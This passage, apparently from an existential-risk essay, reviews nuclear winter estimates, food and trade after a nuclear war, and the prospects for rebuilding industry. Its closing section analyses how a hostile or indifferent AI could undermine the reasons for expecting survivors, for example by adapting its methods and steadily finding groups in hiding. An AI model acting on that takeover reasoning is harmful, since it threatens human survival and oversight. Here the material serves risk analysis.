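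The high estimates come mainly from researchers around Alan Robock at Rutgers and Brian Toon at the University of Colorado. They assume that rain fails to wash out about 80% of the soot, a figure based on work from 1990. The best-known low estimate comes from a team led by Jon Reisner at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. In 2018, Reisner's team simulated the smallest war in the table, with 100 bombs about as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. The simulated fires produced 3.7 Tg of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometres, where rain would soon remove it. When the team put 5 Tg of soot directly into the upper air, its climate model showed about as much cooling as the Rutgers and Colorado models had. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how the fires and smoke would behave, and much less about how the climate would respond.

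Critics of the Los Alamos work had three main complaints. The simulation covered only 40 minutes, while the firestorm in Hiroshima burned for two or three hours. The simulated district had too little fuel to produce a firestorm. And the model left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud, which carries thunderstorms so high. To reach the stratosphere, a completely dry column of smoke would have to be at least 60°C hotter than the surrounding air near the bottom of its climb, and simulated dry firestorms are cooler than that.

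Reisner's team replied in 2019 by simulating a place with far more fuel. This did produce a firestorm, but only about 6% of the soot reached the stratosphere. The simulation still left out the heat from condensation, so it doesn't settle the matter. A third group, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a result in between, with most of the smoke from a firestorm ending up in the upper troposphere.

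The high estimates have weak points too. They assume that nearly every bomb on a city starts a great fire, yet only one of the two cities bombed in 1945 had a firestorm. They also rely on rough figures for fuel, such as the 11 tons per person in the example above. Earlier studies used that average for every rich country, whether people lived in wooden suburbs or concrete towers. *COMBUST* (Uhl, Cook and colleagues, including Robock and Toon, 2025) replaces it for the United States with a map that estimates what could burn in each 250-metre square. Nothing as detailed exists for the other countries in these wars, where buildings can be very different.

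Past fires provide some evidence for the doubters. When Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells in 1991, Carl Sagan, one of the scientists who first proposed nuclear winter, warned that the smoke might disrupt the Asian monsoon. The smoke mostly stayed below about six kilometres, and its effects were regional. But hundreds of separate oil fires don't heat the air the way a single fire several kilometres wide does. Another critic calculated that, if the early nuclear winter models were right, smoke from the Dresden firestorm of February 1945 should have turned day into night over part of Poland, but nobody seems to have reported this.

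American air raids burned 461 square kilometres of Japanese cities in the last months of the Second World War. Robock and Zambri looked for global cooling from the smoke and could not detect any. They argue that this doesn't refute nuclear winter, because the measurements from 1945 are poor and a nuclear war would produce much more smoke. That is fair, but the largest burning of cities in history still provides no positive evidence for nuclear winter.

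Ross (2025) points out in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found the danger of nuclear winter to be severe, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. The laboratories have an obvious interest in doubting it, because if nuclear winter is real, a country that destroyed its enemy in a surprise attack would starve even if nobody fired back. Edward Teller of Livermore, who argued with Sagan in the 1980s, never quite denied that the world might cool, but said there were too many uncertainties to know.

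Ross sympathizes with the civilian scientists, though he accepts that neither side is politically neutral. Robock and Toon, for example, have long campaigned against nuclear weapons. A researcher's motives are a good reason to check their assumptions about fuel loads and rainfall, but we can't infer from those motives how high smoke rises.

### The smoke over Hiroshima

New evidence about the Hiroshima firestorm appeared in 2026. It concerns the towering cloud seen in a famous photograph of the city. Wellerstein (2026) explains in *The clouds of Hiroshima* that this cloud is smoke from the burning city, not the bomb's mushroom cloud, as most people assume. A reconnaissance plane photographed it hours after the bombing, when the wind had carried the mushroom cloud away.

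David Romps, an atmospheric scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues published a way to work out how high this smoke rose in *Geophysical Research Letters*. The navigator of the plane that dropped the bomb wrote "CLOUD GONE" in his log 97 minutes after the explosion, when the plane was about 757 kilometres away at a height of 7.44 kilometres (Starr, 2026, *2 Words in an Overlooked Flight Log Reveal a Chilling Detail*). A military memorandum from the same day recorded that haze, not the curve of the Earth, had hidden the cloud, so the top of the smoke must still have been above the horizon.

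The distance from an observer to the horizon is approximately

d = √(2Rh)

where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres, and h is the observer's height. From the plane, the horizon was about 308 kilometres away. The smoke was another 449 kilometres beyond it, and had to be tall enough to be visible from there. Turning the formula around gives h = d²/2R, or about 16 kilometres. The true minimum is lower, because air bends light slightly around the curve of the Earth and lets people see farther. Romps's team reconstructed that day's weather in three ways and ran 100,000 simulations with slightly different positions, heights and weather. They concluded with 95% confidence that the smoke reached at least 11.3 kilometres.

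This clever work makes it harder to argue that smoke from a burning city can't rise so high, but it depends on two words in a log and one sentence in a memorandum. The stratosphere over Japan in August begins well above 11.3 kilometres, so sunlight might have had to lift the smoke the rest of the way. We can also infer little from the height of the highest smoke about how much of the soot rose that far. The whole fire may have produced only about 0.02 Tg. Hiroshima was built largely of wood, and a modern concrete city might burn less fiercely.

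### What the National Academies concluded

The National Academies published their review in June 2025. Their committee read the existing research and did no modelling of its own. It described four scenarios for future researchers to model: a single explosion, a regional war with 150 warheads, a larger exchange with 400, and a war between major powers with 2,000. It did not estimate soot, cooling or deaths for any of them. Its instructions did not cover radioactive fallout.

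The committee criticized some earlier studies for assuming that countries would fire every weapon they had, and thought they were more likely to fire about half. Xia's largest war uses 4,400 weapons, more than twice as many as the committee's largest. If each warhead produced as much soot as in Xia's war, 2,000 warheads would produce about 68 Tg, which is between the last two rows of the table. The real amount could be much smaller if many warheads hit missile silos in open country, or larger if the attackers chose the biggest and densest cities first.

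The National Academies stress that an estimate of deaths combines uncertainties about how many bombs would fall, how much would burn, how high the smoke would rise, how crops would respond and what governments would do. The number of deaths is therefore much less certain than any one of these. The committee found the largest gaps in knowledge about how cities burn and how people would behave. It called for several teams to model the same wars and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

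The committee avoided saying which side was right about soot. A United Nations panel is now preparing the UN's first assessment of the subject since 1988, and Ross expects it in 2027. *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a collection of papers from Pugwash, an organization of scientists concerned about weapons, lists the panel among the efforts to update the science.

The dispute is bitter, but it matters less for human survival because many people would survive under either side's results. If the Los Alamos researchers are right, a war between the great powers would kill hundreds of millions of people directly, and more through the collapse of trade and industry, but most harvests outside the war zone would survive. About a billion people would be left if the Rutgers and Colorado researchers are right. With less soot than in Xia's worst case, the number of survivors could be several times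 larger, so anyone who expects extinction needs a reason outside this dispute to think it would be much smaller.

### Could people grow enough food in the cold?

Farmers would not keep planting maize in fields where it had just frozen. Researchers at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) have studied what they might grow instead. *ALLFED's 2025 Highlights* (JuanGarcia, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation which found that changing which crops grow where could roughly double the world's food production in the worst years of a severe nuclear winter. For example, farmers near the equator could plant hardy crops that now grow in the north and protect them from frost with the methods used there.

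If the remaining food in Xia's worst case could feed 1.36 billion people, twice as much could feed about 2.7 billion, though more than half of humanity would still starve. This is only a rough estimate, because the 1.36 billion figure and the doubling come from different crop models.

Seaweed is another possible food, because it grows quickly, needs no farmland and can live in cool water under a dim sun. An ALLFED study of a 150 Tg winter found that people could grow it on a large scale to feed themselves, fish and farm animals. Nobody could live on seaweed alone, partly because many kinds contain too much iodine. Factories could also grow edible bacteria without sunlight by feeding them hydrogen or natural gas. Such foods would help provide protein and vitamins that a diet of hardy crops might lack.

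All of this would have to happen fast, because food reserves would run out within months. People would need the right seeds in the right countries before the second growing season. Xia's team left most of these adaptations out of its estimates and doubted that anyone could make all the changes in time to help much in the second year. Farmers in the tropics don't keep stores of northern seed, and governments that had just lost their trading partners might not give any away.

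The cold would also make this harder to organize. JuanGarcia and colleagues report that frost could reach deep enough to freeze up to nine million kilometres of city water pipes, cutting off water to more than two billion people. In another study, the group estimates that a war between the United States and Russia would destroy 3% of the world's industry, but that shortages of parts and materials would cut total output by as much as 25%. Seaweed farms need rope and boats, and bacteria need steel tanks and electricity, so these foods would be most useful in countries that had kept their industry and less useful where people most needed them.

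### What would happen to the food trade?

Xia's assumption that all food trade stops is nearly right for the largest war. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) models the trade in wheat, maize, rice and soybeans as a network that links each exporter to its customers. It uses Xia's harvest estimates for the third year after a war, the worst year. If a country's harvest falls by 30%, the model cuts each of its exports by 30%.

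Even at 5 Tg, some countries would lose half of their imported maize. At 37 Tg, most countries would lose at least half of their food imports, and at 150 Tg, imports would almost disappear. Imports would fall this much because the countries that sell most of the world's grain, such as the United States, Canada and Russia, have cold climates. Australia would be the last major wheat exporter after the 37 Tg war, and if it stopped selling, the world's wheat trade would effectively end. The rice trade would shrink less because India, a large exporter, would stay fairly warm.

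Jehn and colleagues also compared nuclear winter with infrastructure loss, and found that nuclear winter did more damage to trade when both reduced wheat harvests by about the same amount. Infrastructure loss reduces harvests everywhere by a similar share, so most countries lose between a quarter and half of their imports, whereas nuclear winter leaves some countries almost untouched and others with nothing. If both happened together, many countries would lose 70% to 100% of their imports. This is less than the two losses added together, because crops killed by cold can't also be lost to a lack of fertilizer.

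The collapse in trade could be worse than the model suggests. A government whose harvest had fallen by 30% would probably keep all its grain at home instead of exporting 70% of the usual amount. India restricted rice exports in 2023 over far smaller worries. But the collapse could also be milder, because the model allows no new trade routes. In the model, a country that loses its American supplier cannot switch to a Brazilian one.

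In the smaller wars, hundreds of millions of people could live or die depending on whether trade continues, but after the largest wars there would be too little grain left to sell for trade to save many.

### Reasons to expect fewer survivors

Xia's count stops after two years, but in the 150 Tg war, crop production is lowest in the third and fourth years, at about 90% below normal. Some of the billion people who had survived until then would starve unless they had learned to grow other foods or moved somewhere warmer, though they would have had two years to do so.

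**Ultraviolet light.** Soot heats the stratosphere and speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone, the gas that protects people and plants from most of the sun's ultraviolet light. After the 150 Tg war, UV-B, the most harmful ultraviolet light that reaches the ground, would first fall by about 90% because the soot would block it, according to *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026). By the eighth or ninth year, UV-B would be about 40% stronger than normal, because the soot clears faster than the ozone recovers. The ultraviolet index, which the World Health Organization calls "extreme" above 11, would pass 35 in the tropics.

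The effect on skin cancer would be small. After the 5 Tg war, up to 75,000 more people would die of it over the following century. After the 150 Tg war, slightly fewer people than normal would die of it, because the dark years would prevent more deaths than the bright years caused. Both figures assume that people spend as much time outdoors as they do now and that the war kills nobody in other ways.

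Damage to food would be much more serious, and Xu and colleagues say no one has measured it yet. Strong ultraviolet light can stunt crops and kill the plankton that fish depend on. It would arrive just as the weather was warming and harvests were starting to recover, which could prolong the famine. But people would have several years' warning, and they could choose tougher crops or shade their seedlings.

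**Breakdown of society.** In *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the international relations scholar Nick Ritchie argues that even a "limited" nuclear war could set off a chain of failures in food, water, power, trade and finance, far from any explosion, and overwhelm governments just when people most needed them. Xia's estimates leave out almost all of these effects. A country might have food for a quarter of its people and still lose most of that quarter because it had no diesel to deliver the food or because militias fought over it.

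This is probably the best reason to think that an estimate of a billion survivors is too high. But it applies less to subsistence farmers. Their problem during a nuclear winter would be the weather, which Xia's model does include. Many of them live in the tropical countries where the cold would be mildest.

Brian Toon, who has worked on nuclear winter for four decades and co-wrote Xia's study, lectured at Stanford University in October 2026. The announcement, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), says that the explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as the fallout. Environmental changes and the breakdown of society could then kill ten times as many again, "approaching the population of the planet".

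It goes further than that study. Toon adds the breakdown of society, which the models don't cover, and he gives only a possible upper end for the number of deaths. The same announcement says these deaths are hard to predict, with estimates ranging from none to everyone. "Approaching" could also still leave many survivors. If the war and the famine killed 99% of humanity, about 80 million people would remain.

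Toon compares nuclear winter to the effects of the asteroid that struck the Earth 66 million years ago and wiped out about 75% of known species. He says the asteroid's effects were physically similar but more extreme. Scientists think it put thousands of teragrams of soot into the air, many times more than the largest war in the table. Almost no land animal heavier than about 25 kilograms survived, which is a bad sign for a species as large as ours. But none of those large animals could store grain, build fires or sail to a warmer place, and many smaller animals survived without these abilities.

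### What would have to be true for no one to survive?

A group of 1,000 people needs about 700 million kilocalories a year, or roughly 200 metric tons of grain. One large steel silo can hold the 2,000 tons they would need for ten years, and the world harvests around 3 billion tons of grain every year. Everyone would die of hunger only if no group anywhere kept a full silo, or found as much food some other way, until sunlight returned.

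Xia's worst case, with 150 Tg of soot, still leaves enough food for about a million groups of 1,000 people. To reduce that to almost nothing, the soot would have to be much thicker or last much longer, so that hardy crops froze even near the equator and in Australia. Larger future arsenals might be able to do this. It would be hard with today's, since 150 Tg is already near the high end of the estimates for a war between the United States and Russia.

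Fishing would have to fail as well. The sea cools more slowly than the land, and plankton growth would fall by about 37% in the 150 Tg war. Wild fish from the sea now provide only about 0.5% of humanity's calories, but that is enough for 33 million people. If the catch fell by half, it could still supply enough calories for more than 16 million, and some people already fish from small boats that need no fuel.

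To leave no survivors, fighting over food would have to destroy food everywhere instead of just changing who ate it. A gang that robs a village usually wants the grain, so somebody still eats it. The fighting could easily kill most of the people who might otherwise have lived, but it would also leave more food for the winners.

Fallout could kill everyone only if it reached deadly levels across the Southern Hemisphere. Xia's study and the National Academies both excluded fallout, so neither can rule this out. But Rodriguez expected deadly fallout to cover only a small part of the Northern Hemisphere, and very few likely targets are south of the equator.

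A nuclear war alone is therefore very unlikely to kill everyone, even if the most pessimistic scientists are right about the soot. The danger would be greater if another disaster struck while the survivors were hungry and scattered. For example, an engineered disease released during the fighting could spread among refugees and reach the warm countries that had escaped the worst of the cold. Rodriguez thought extinction fairly unlikely even after such a war.

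## Could the survivors rebuild an industrial civilization?

Survivors of a global collapse would very probably regain farming and organized states. They would probably regain industry too, but estimates of the time needed range from about a century to tens of thousands of years. The evidence is fairly good for bare survival, since about a billion people, many of them already farmers, would live through even the worst modelled nuclear war. It is weaker for each later stage of recovery. Estimates of recovery time usually start from a harder case, in which people have gone back to hunting and gathering, because a species that could recover from that could recover from almost anything milder.

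### Farming began many times, but industry only once

People in the Near East, China, Mexico, the Andes and elsewhere began farming independently, all within several thousand years of the end of the last ice age. So many separate beginnings suggest that farming doesn't depend on rare luck, though their timing suggests that it needs a mild and stable climate. Rodriguez discusses these implications in a sequel to her work on extinction, which she drafted in 2019 and 2020 and later published with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong.

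Florian Jehn, in *How long until recovery after collapse*, estimates how long each stage would take.

| Stage | Evidence | Typical time | Independent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering to early farming | Archaeology, especially in the Near East | 2,000 years, or perhaps 500 after a partial setback | Several |
| Early farming to complex states | 23 regional histories | 2,500 years | Several, including China, Egypt and the Andes |
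| Complex states to industry | Share of workers in farming since 1300 | 500 years | One |

For the first stage, Jehn uses a study that estimated past population sizes from radiocarbon dates, since more people leave more remains. Most populations that shrank took 100 to 500 years to recover, and the slowest took about 2,000. Those that had suffered frequent setbacks recovered faster, so he worries that modern societies, which have had little practice at recovering, might take longer.

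The three stages together take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Jehn calls these figures very rough, and they assume good conditions. He thinks a return to pre-industrial states is likely but is unsure whether industry would return. He also doubts that people would easily repeat the first stage, since humans lived without farming for most of their history. But survivors could probably skip much of that stage because they would already have maize and wheat, which early farmers had to breed from wild grasses.

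The industrial revolution began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. Rodriguez points out that this is weaker evidence that industrialization is rare than it seems, because British machines and ideas spread around the world before anyone else could invent them independently. Rome and China may also have come close to industrializing. The Roman Empire had growing coal production, long-distance trade and property rights. China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) had blast furnaces, printing with movable type and water-powered textile machines, but its progress stalled in the thirteenth century, when the Song finally fell. Some historians think Rome and China were just unlucky, while others think Britain had an unusual combination of cheap coal, high wages, colonial wealth and a culture that encouraged invention.

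Rodriguez turns this disagreement into a range of waiting times. She assumes that industry is equally likely to begin in any year once people farm, so the chance that it begins within t years is

P = 1 − e^(−t/m)

where m is the average wait. If industry was about as likely as not to appear by the time it did, she puts m at about 10,000 years. If there was only a 10% chance of it appearing so soon, m is about 90,000 years. Historians can't tell which is closer from a single event.

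### What the survivors would inherit

People rebuilding industry would have advantages that eighteenth-century Britons lacked. Lewis Dartnell, a professor at the University of Westminster, wrote *The Knowledge* (2014) as a guide to rebuilding from scratch. He told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that the frame of a fallen skyscraper would still be a very rich ore after 1,000 years of rust. Rodriguez, who draws heavily on his book, adds that the first precise metal screw took 200 to 300 years to perfect, but survivors could take one from an old workshop and use it to cut more. In the 1980s a machinist built an entire metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. During the Bosnian War, civilians made floating generators out of car alternators.

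Some of the most valuable knowledge is also easy to pass on. Dartnell's first choice is germ theory, the idea that living things too small to see cause infectious disease. People could check it for themselves with a microscope. To show this, he made glass, which can be shaped into a lens, from sand, seashells and soda ash in a weekend. Soap, boiled water, and a drink of sugar and salt for diarrhoea would save many lives without any industry. With simple machinery and crop rotation, one farm worker could feed five other people, who could then do other work.

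Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries in the world, about 700,000 of them in countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear-armed allies. Some 80,000 are in countries with very dry regions, where books could last for centuries. Written instructions matter because people can forget a technique even when its products survive. Although the Pantheon remained standing, builders largely lost the ability to make concrete structures after Rome fell and did not regain it until the nineteenth century.

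The philosopher William MacAskill is also optimistic in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video based on the book's chapter about collapse, notes that 80 million survivors would be about as many people as lived in 2500 BC. But they would have machines to take apart and copy, and some of them might be engineers or chemists.

Rodriguez estimates how much each of these advantages would speed up a second industrial revolution.

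| Factor | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover equipment | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge, mainly from books | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All of these multiplied together | About 3 to 90 times |

An average wait of 10,000 years then becomes 100 to 3,700 years, and a wait of 90,000 years becomes 1,000 to 33,000. Most of this reduction comes from institutions and values, such as property rights and the scientific method, and Rodriguez calls the estimate of their effect very speculative. Without that effect, recovery would be about 0.5 to 9 times as fast as the original industrial revolution, so it could be slower.

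She puts the chance of recovery between 97% and 99.99%, if natural disasters cause extinction no more often than the long survival of the genus *Homo* suggests. The calculation includes natural extinction as the only way to fail, so it leaves out war and permanent obstacles to recovery. It is still a good reason to think that survivors would have enough time.

### How long would it take to return to 8 billion people?

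If a population grows at a steady yearly rate g, the time it needs to reach 8 billion is

years = ln(8 billion ÷ number of survivors) ÷ ln(1 + g)

| Survivors | Growth of 0.5% a year | Growth of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1,340 years | 672 years |
| 1 billion | 417 years | 209 years |

The world's population grew by about 0.9% a year between 1800 and 2022, helped greatly by industry and medicine. Northern Song China may have matched that rate without industry. Rodriguez cites records showing that salt sales there grew by about 1% a year from 995 to 1078. Salt sales are a good guide to population because rich and poor people eat similar amounts of salt.

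Growth of 1% a year was rare before 1800. Between Roman times and 1700, the world's population grew by only about 0.05% a year, and at that rate 10 million people would need more than 13,000 years to become 8 billion. The growth rate matters more than the number of survivors. Starting with 10 million people instead of a billion roughly triples the time needed to reach 8 billion, while cutting growth from 1% to 0.05% makes it twenty times longer.

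Knowledge of germs would help children survive, but food would eventually limit population growth. Nearly half of humanity now depends on nitrogen fertilizer from factories, so the population probably couldn't return to 8 billion before industry did. Industry could return long before the population recovered, since the world had fewer than a billion people when Britain industrialized.

### The fossil fuel objection

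Britain industrialized by burning easily reached coal, and people have since used up much of the world's supply. Survivors might need advanced machines to reach the fuel required to build those machines. Do the Math's *Shedding our Fossil Fuel Suit* argues that most of what surrounds people in rich countries plausibly exists because of fossil fuels, since modern inventions built on one another while cheap energy was available.

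Dartnell agrees that oil would be hard to get but thinks there is plenty of coal near the surface. The coal geologist Chapman disagreed in the Geological Society's *Coaled comfort* (2008), saying the industry had already dug up most of the easily mined coal and that much of what remained in China lay more than a kilometre down. Both may be right, because Chapman was talking about an industry that supplies billions of people. Rodriguez notes that a single surface mine in the United States, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain produced in 1850. That mine would be useful only to survivors who lived nearby or had railways.

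People without coal could use wood, or charcoal made from it, to run an industrial country on the scale of Victorian Britain, but not an industrial world of billions. Ironworkers used charcoal for thousands of years, and Brazil still makes a good deal of its steel with it. Each year, a hectare of managed woodland grows wood with about as much heat in it as 2.5 tons of coal. Matching Britain's 50 million tons of coal in 1850 would take 20 million hectares, which is almost the whole area of Great Britain but only 0.5% of the world's forests. Charcoal would need at least twice as much land, because making it wastes much of the wood's heat. Replacing all the coal the world burns today would take nearly every forest on Earth, even without that loss.

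Land would be plentiful at first. Dartnell expects forests to grow back over abandoned farms within a decade or two. As the population rose, fields and woods would again compete for land, as in Elizabethan England, where rising wood prices pushed people toward coal.

Survivors who understood magnets and copper wire could fit generators to waterwheels and windmills of almost medieval design. Rodriguez reports that one traditional windmill with a generator produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours in a year, more than the roughly 40,000 that an average European uses across all forms of energy. Solar panels would have to come later because they need silicon nearly as pure as that in computer chips, but mirrors could focus sunlight to boil water and drive a steam engine. It would be harder to produce the concentrated heat that smelters and cement kilns need.

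In a 2015 essay, Dartnell asked whether people could industrialize without fossil fuels. The Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* reports that he thought it might be possible but extremely difficult, and that the best hope was wood combined with renewable electricity. A shortage of fossil fuels would probably make new industry smaller and slower to develop, but not prevent it. The shortage will become a bigger obstacle if people keep burning accessible coal, which is one of MacAskill's reasons for wanting to leave it in the ground.

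### Lost skills, a warmer climate and more fighting

Books can't replace every specialist. Dartnell says that libraries mostly explain how people do things now, which is little help to someone without the tools. While writing *The Knowledge*, he downloaded about 10 gigabytes of documents on simple technology and found 80% of them useless and 5% "absolute gold dust". The book has only 300 pages and covers mathematics in a footnote. He would like to see engineers try to build a technological society on a desert island, but a realistic trial would take years and thousands of people.

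Small populations also lose skills that nobody can write down. Most apprentices end up slightly worse than their teacher, and a few end up better. A large population has enough of these exceptional learners to preserve or improve a craft, but a small one may not. Rodriguez expects survivors to lose some skills this way until their numbers recover.

A damaged climate could be a more lasting problem. The cold of a nuclear winter would pass within a couple of decades, but extreme warming from greenhouse gases could last for hundreds of thousands of years. This possibility is the main reason Rodriguez now considers stagnation somewhat more likely than when she wrote her draft. MacAskill is less worried about warming. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), a critique of the book, he argues that farmers could adapt, that temperate regions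 would suffer less than the tropics, and that frozen land farther north would become usable. But he was discussing whether warming could cause a collapse, and a rich society with plant breeders and weather forecasts can adapt more easily than survivors can.

War could also keep interrupting recovery. A reader of Rodriguez's draft worried that the struggle for food would kill most of the people inclined to read books and rebuild. Later wars could cut off the trade that even simple machines depend on. Rubber, for example, comes from trees that grow only in the tropics, so a northern town would need peaceful relations with people thousands of kilometres away to get new tyres.

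Survivors might also blame technology for the disaster and refuse to rebuild it. Rodriguez doubts that this could stop recovery for long, because every group would have to keep refusing for centuries while its neighbours were tempted by better tools and weapons.

### A model of repeated collapse

A rebuilt civilization might collapse again. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates ten futures over 1,000 years, partly to explore whether distant civilizations would be active often enough for astronomers to detect them.

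Each society in the model starts with a stock of resources and uses a fixed amount every year. It collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. After a set number of dormant years, it starts again with a fraction of its original stock. Its "duty cycle" is the share of the 1,000 years in which it is active.

For example, in the future called Living with the Land, the society begins with 600 units of resources, uses 2.5 a year and faces no random disasters, so it collapses after 240 years. It then stays dormant for 100 years and restarts with 60 units, which last 24 years. Six of these revivals fit into the millennium, so the society is active for 240 + 6 × 24 = 384 years, or 38% of the time. Blanco and colleagues ran each future 200 times with slightly different numbers, and their average for this one was also 38%.

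| Future | Kind of society | Average collapses in 1,000 years | Share of time active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Age | Equal and stable, with abundant resources | 0 | 100% |
| Deus Ex Machina | Rapid technological expansion | 1.5 | 91% |
| Ouroboros | Repeated growth and collapse | 2 | 87% |
| Restoration | Rebuilding after an earlier collapse | 7.5 | 57% |
| Living with the Land | Low-impact, limited by its environment | 6.6 | 38% |

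Seven of the ten societies collapsed in every run. The most important factors were usually how fast a society used up its resources and what fraction it had left to restart with. In Ouroboros, raising that fraction from 15% to 60% reduced the number of collapses from three to one. Random disasters mattered most in a high-technology future called Sword of Damocles, which had a 0.5% chance of one each year.

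Blanco and colleagues chose most of these numbers to fit stories about each future, and they acknowledge that the values for recovery are "not based on empirical observation". One odd choice is that the low-impact society in Living with the Land uses up its resources faster than any of the other nine, which helps explain why it does so badly. The model also counts a society as active whenever it has resources left, and the society's level of technology affects nothing else in the equations. Keeping every book and machine would therefore not speed up recovery in the model unless someone also changed the recovery numbers by hand.

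The model can't estimate the chance of a permanent collapse either, because every society in it automatically restarts after its dormant period. It deserves almost no weight as a forecast for humanity, but it illustrates how a society that restarts with very little can spend most of its time recovering.

### How a survivable collapse could become an existential catastrophe

A second disaster might strike while people were still few and poor. Even a full recovery would bring back the ability to build nuclear and biological weapons, and with it the risk of another collapse. If humanity had a 90% chance of recovering from each collapse, its chance of recovering from five would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. The chance of recovery might also fall each time. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* argues that each civilization uses the resources that are easiest to get first, and that although soil and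 forests may grow back, recycling always loses some metal. If the chance of recovery started at 90% and fell by ten percentage points after each collapse, the chance of recovering from all five would be 15%.

Permanent stagnation would be an existential catastrophe even if no second disaster came for a very long time. Rodriguez describes a trap in which farmers grow barely enough to eat, so nobody risks a harvest on a new method, and the population stays too small to produce many new ideas. Societies have fallen into such traps before and escaped. For the stagnation to be permanent, every society on Earth would have to stay trapped until humanity died out.

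Survivors might also rebuild industry under a worse political order. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, wrote the chapter *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* in the book *How Worlds Collapse*. Summarizing it in a comment on the video by A Happier World, he wrote that extinction and unrecoverable collapse are both unlikely but possible, and that it matters more which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world. For example, warlords could seize the grain stores after a collapse, and their descendants could industrialize with forced labour. Population and technology would then have recovered without self-government, and modern surveillance might make the regime impossible to remove.

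Democracy has been widespread for only a short part of history, so a rebuilt civilization might be less democratic than ours. But peoples as far apart as the ancient Athenians and the Iroquois developed ways to govern themselves, and Australia and New Zealand, two of the best refuges from a nuclear winter, are stable democracies.

According to *Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse*, some researchers want to make preventing collapse or improving recovery a top priority, while others think recovery is already likely enough to justify concentrating on extinction or dystopia instead.

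The best argument for the second camp is that recovery, like the survival of the species, needs only one group to succeed. Rodriguez found it very hard to imagine a catastrophe that would do equal damage everywhere, so some survivors would probably have working dams, good soil or a university library. Most groups could fail for thousands of years, but once one had rebuilt a steel industry, others could copy it.

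This argument is convincing for industry but weaker for politics. With many groups, someone will probably build steam engines again, but the first group to do so may not be one the others would choose to live under. After the first industrial revolution, Britain and a few other industrial powers took control of much of the world within about a century.

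## Why might an AI defeat the usual reasons for expecting survivors?

A nuclear winter or a solar storm would leave survivors partly because neither can respond to them. Soot falls out of the sky at the same rate however much grain people have stored, and a solar storm can't be redirected at the transformers it missed. An AI could find out where people had survived and act again, which weakens most of the usual reasons for expecting survivors. But today's AI, unlike a storm, depends on a great many people to keep it running.

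The chance that some people survive a catastrophe depends heavily on whether its cause is an event, an adversary or an indifferent power. An event, such as an eruption or an exchange of missiles, does its damage and stops. An adversary targets people and changes its methods when they defend themselves. An indifferent power harms people by changing their surroundings for its own ends. For example, farmers who drain a marsh kill its frogs without intending to.

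AI could cause a catastrophe in any of these ways. If a faulty AI system brought down power grids and then stopped working, the catastrophe would be an event, and people would have the same prospects as in any other long blackout. The harder cases are an AI that hunts for survivors and one that takes no notice of them.

### The usual reasons, one by one

| Reason to expect survivors | After an event | Against an AI that hunts people | Under an AI that ignores people |
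|---|---|---|---|
| There are 8 billion people | Very few disasters are large enough | Slows the AI while it is short of machines | Little help |
| They live all over the world | Some places escape | Delays the search | Helps until the changes spread |
| They live in different ways | What ruins one group may spare another | The AI can change its method from place to place | Helps until no way of life works |
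| Groups fail for separate reasons | They rarely all fail together | One planner can attack them all | They all share one environment |
| The shock ends | Whoever is left can rebuild | It lasts as long as the AI does | It may grow worse for centuries |
| People can adapt | The damage doesn't adapt in return | The AI can adapt too | Helps only if the changes are slow |

A country has to raise and train every soldier, but someone can copy a trained AI onto another computer in minutes. The size of the human population would therefore be less of an obstacle to an AI than to a human enemy. It would still be an obstacle, because an AI needs machines or human helpers to reach people in places like mountain villages, and those take time to build or recruit.

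Separate local disasters are very unlikely to destroy every group of survivors by chance, but a hostile AI could try to destroy them all. In the formula for extinction with a common cause, this would raise the part of the risk that adding more groups cannot reduce. Failures can also spread without hostility. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that if essential institutions depend on the same AI models, one error may reach all of them.

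**A shock that ends.** This is probably the most important difference. Suppose 800 groups of survivors are in hiding, and each has a 5% chance every year that an AI finds and destroys it. The expected number left after t years is

800 × 0.95^t

About five groups would remain after a century, and the chance that any remained after two centuries would be roughly 3%. Doubling the initial number of groups would delay this outcome by only 14 years, whereas in an ordinary catastrophe it would make extinction far less likely.

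The 5% figure is invented, and the calculation leaves out births. If survivors founded new groups faster than the AI destroyed old ones, humanity could last indefinitely. But a growing population that clears new fields is also easier for the AI to find.

An AI might give survivors less time to adapt than a natural disaster would, because it could respond to what they do. If farmers plant hardier crops after a cold summer, the next summer won't be colder as a result. But a hiding place or a defence against an adversary works only until the adversary finds a way around it. How much this matters depends on which side learns faster. A capable AI might run many experiments at once, while each group of survivors had only its own experience to learn from.

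None of this shows that extinction is likely. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts it has to explain separately why people would fail to intervene, survive, adapt and preserve what they need. Evidence for one of these steps is not evidence for the next. An AI might be very good at breaking into computers and still have no way to reach people who don't use them.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

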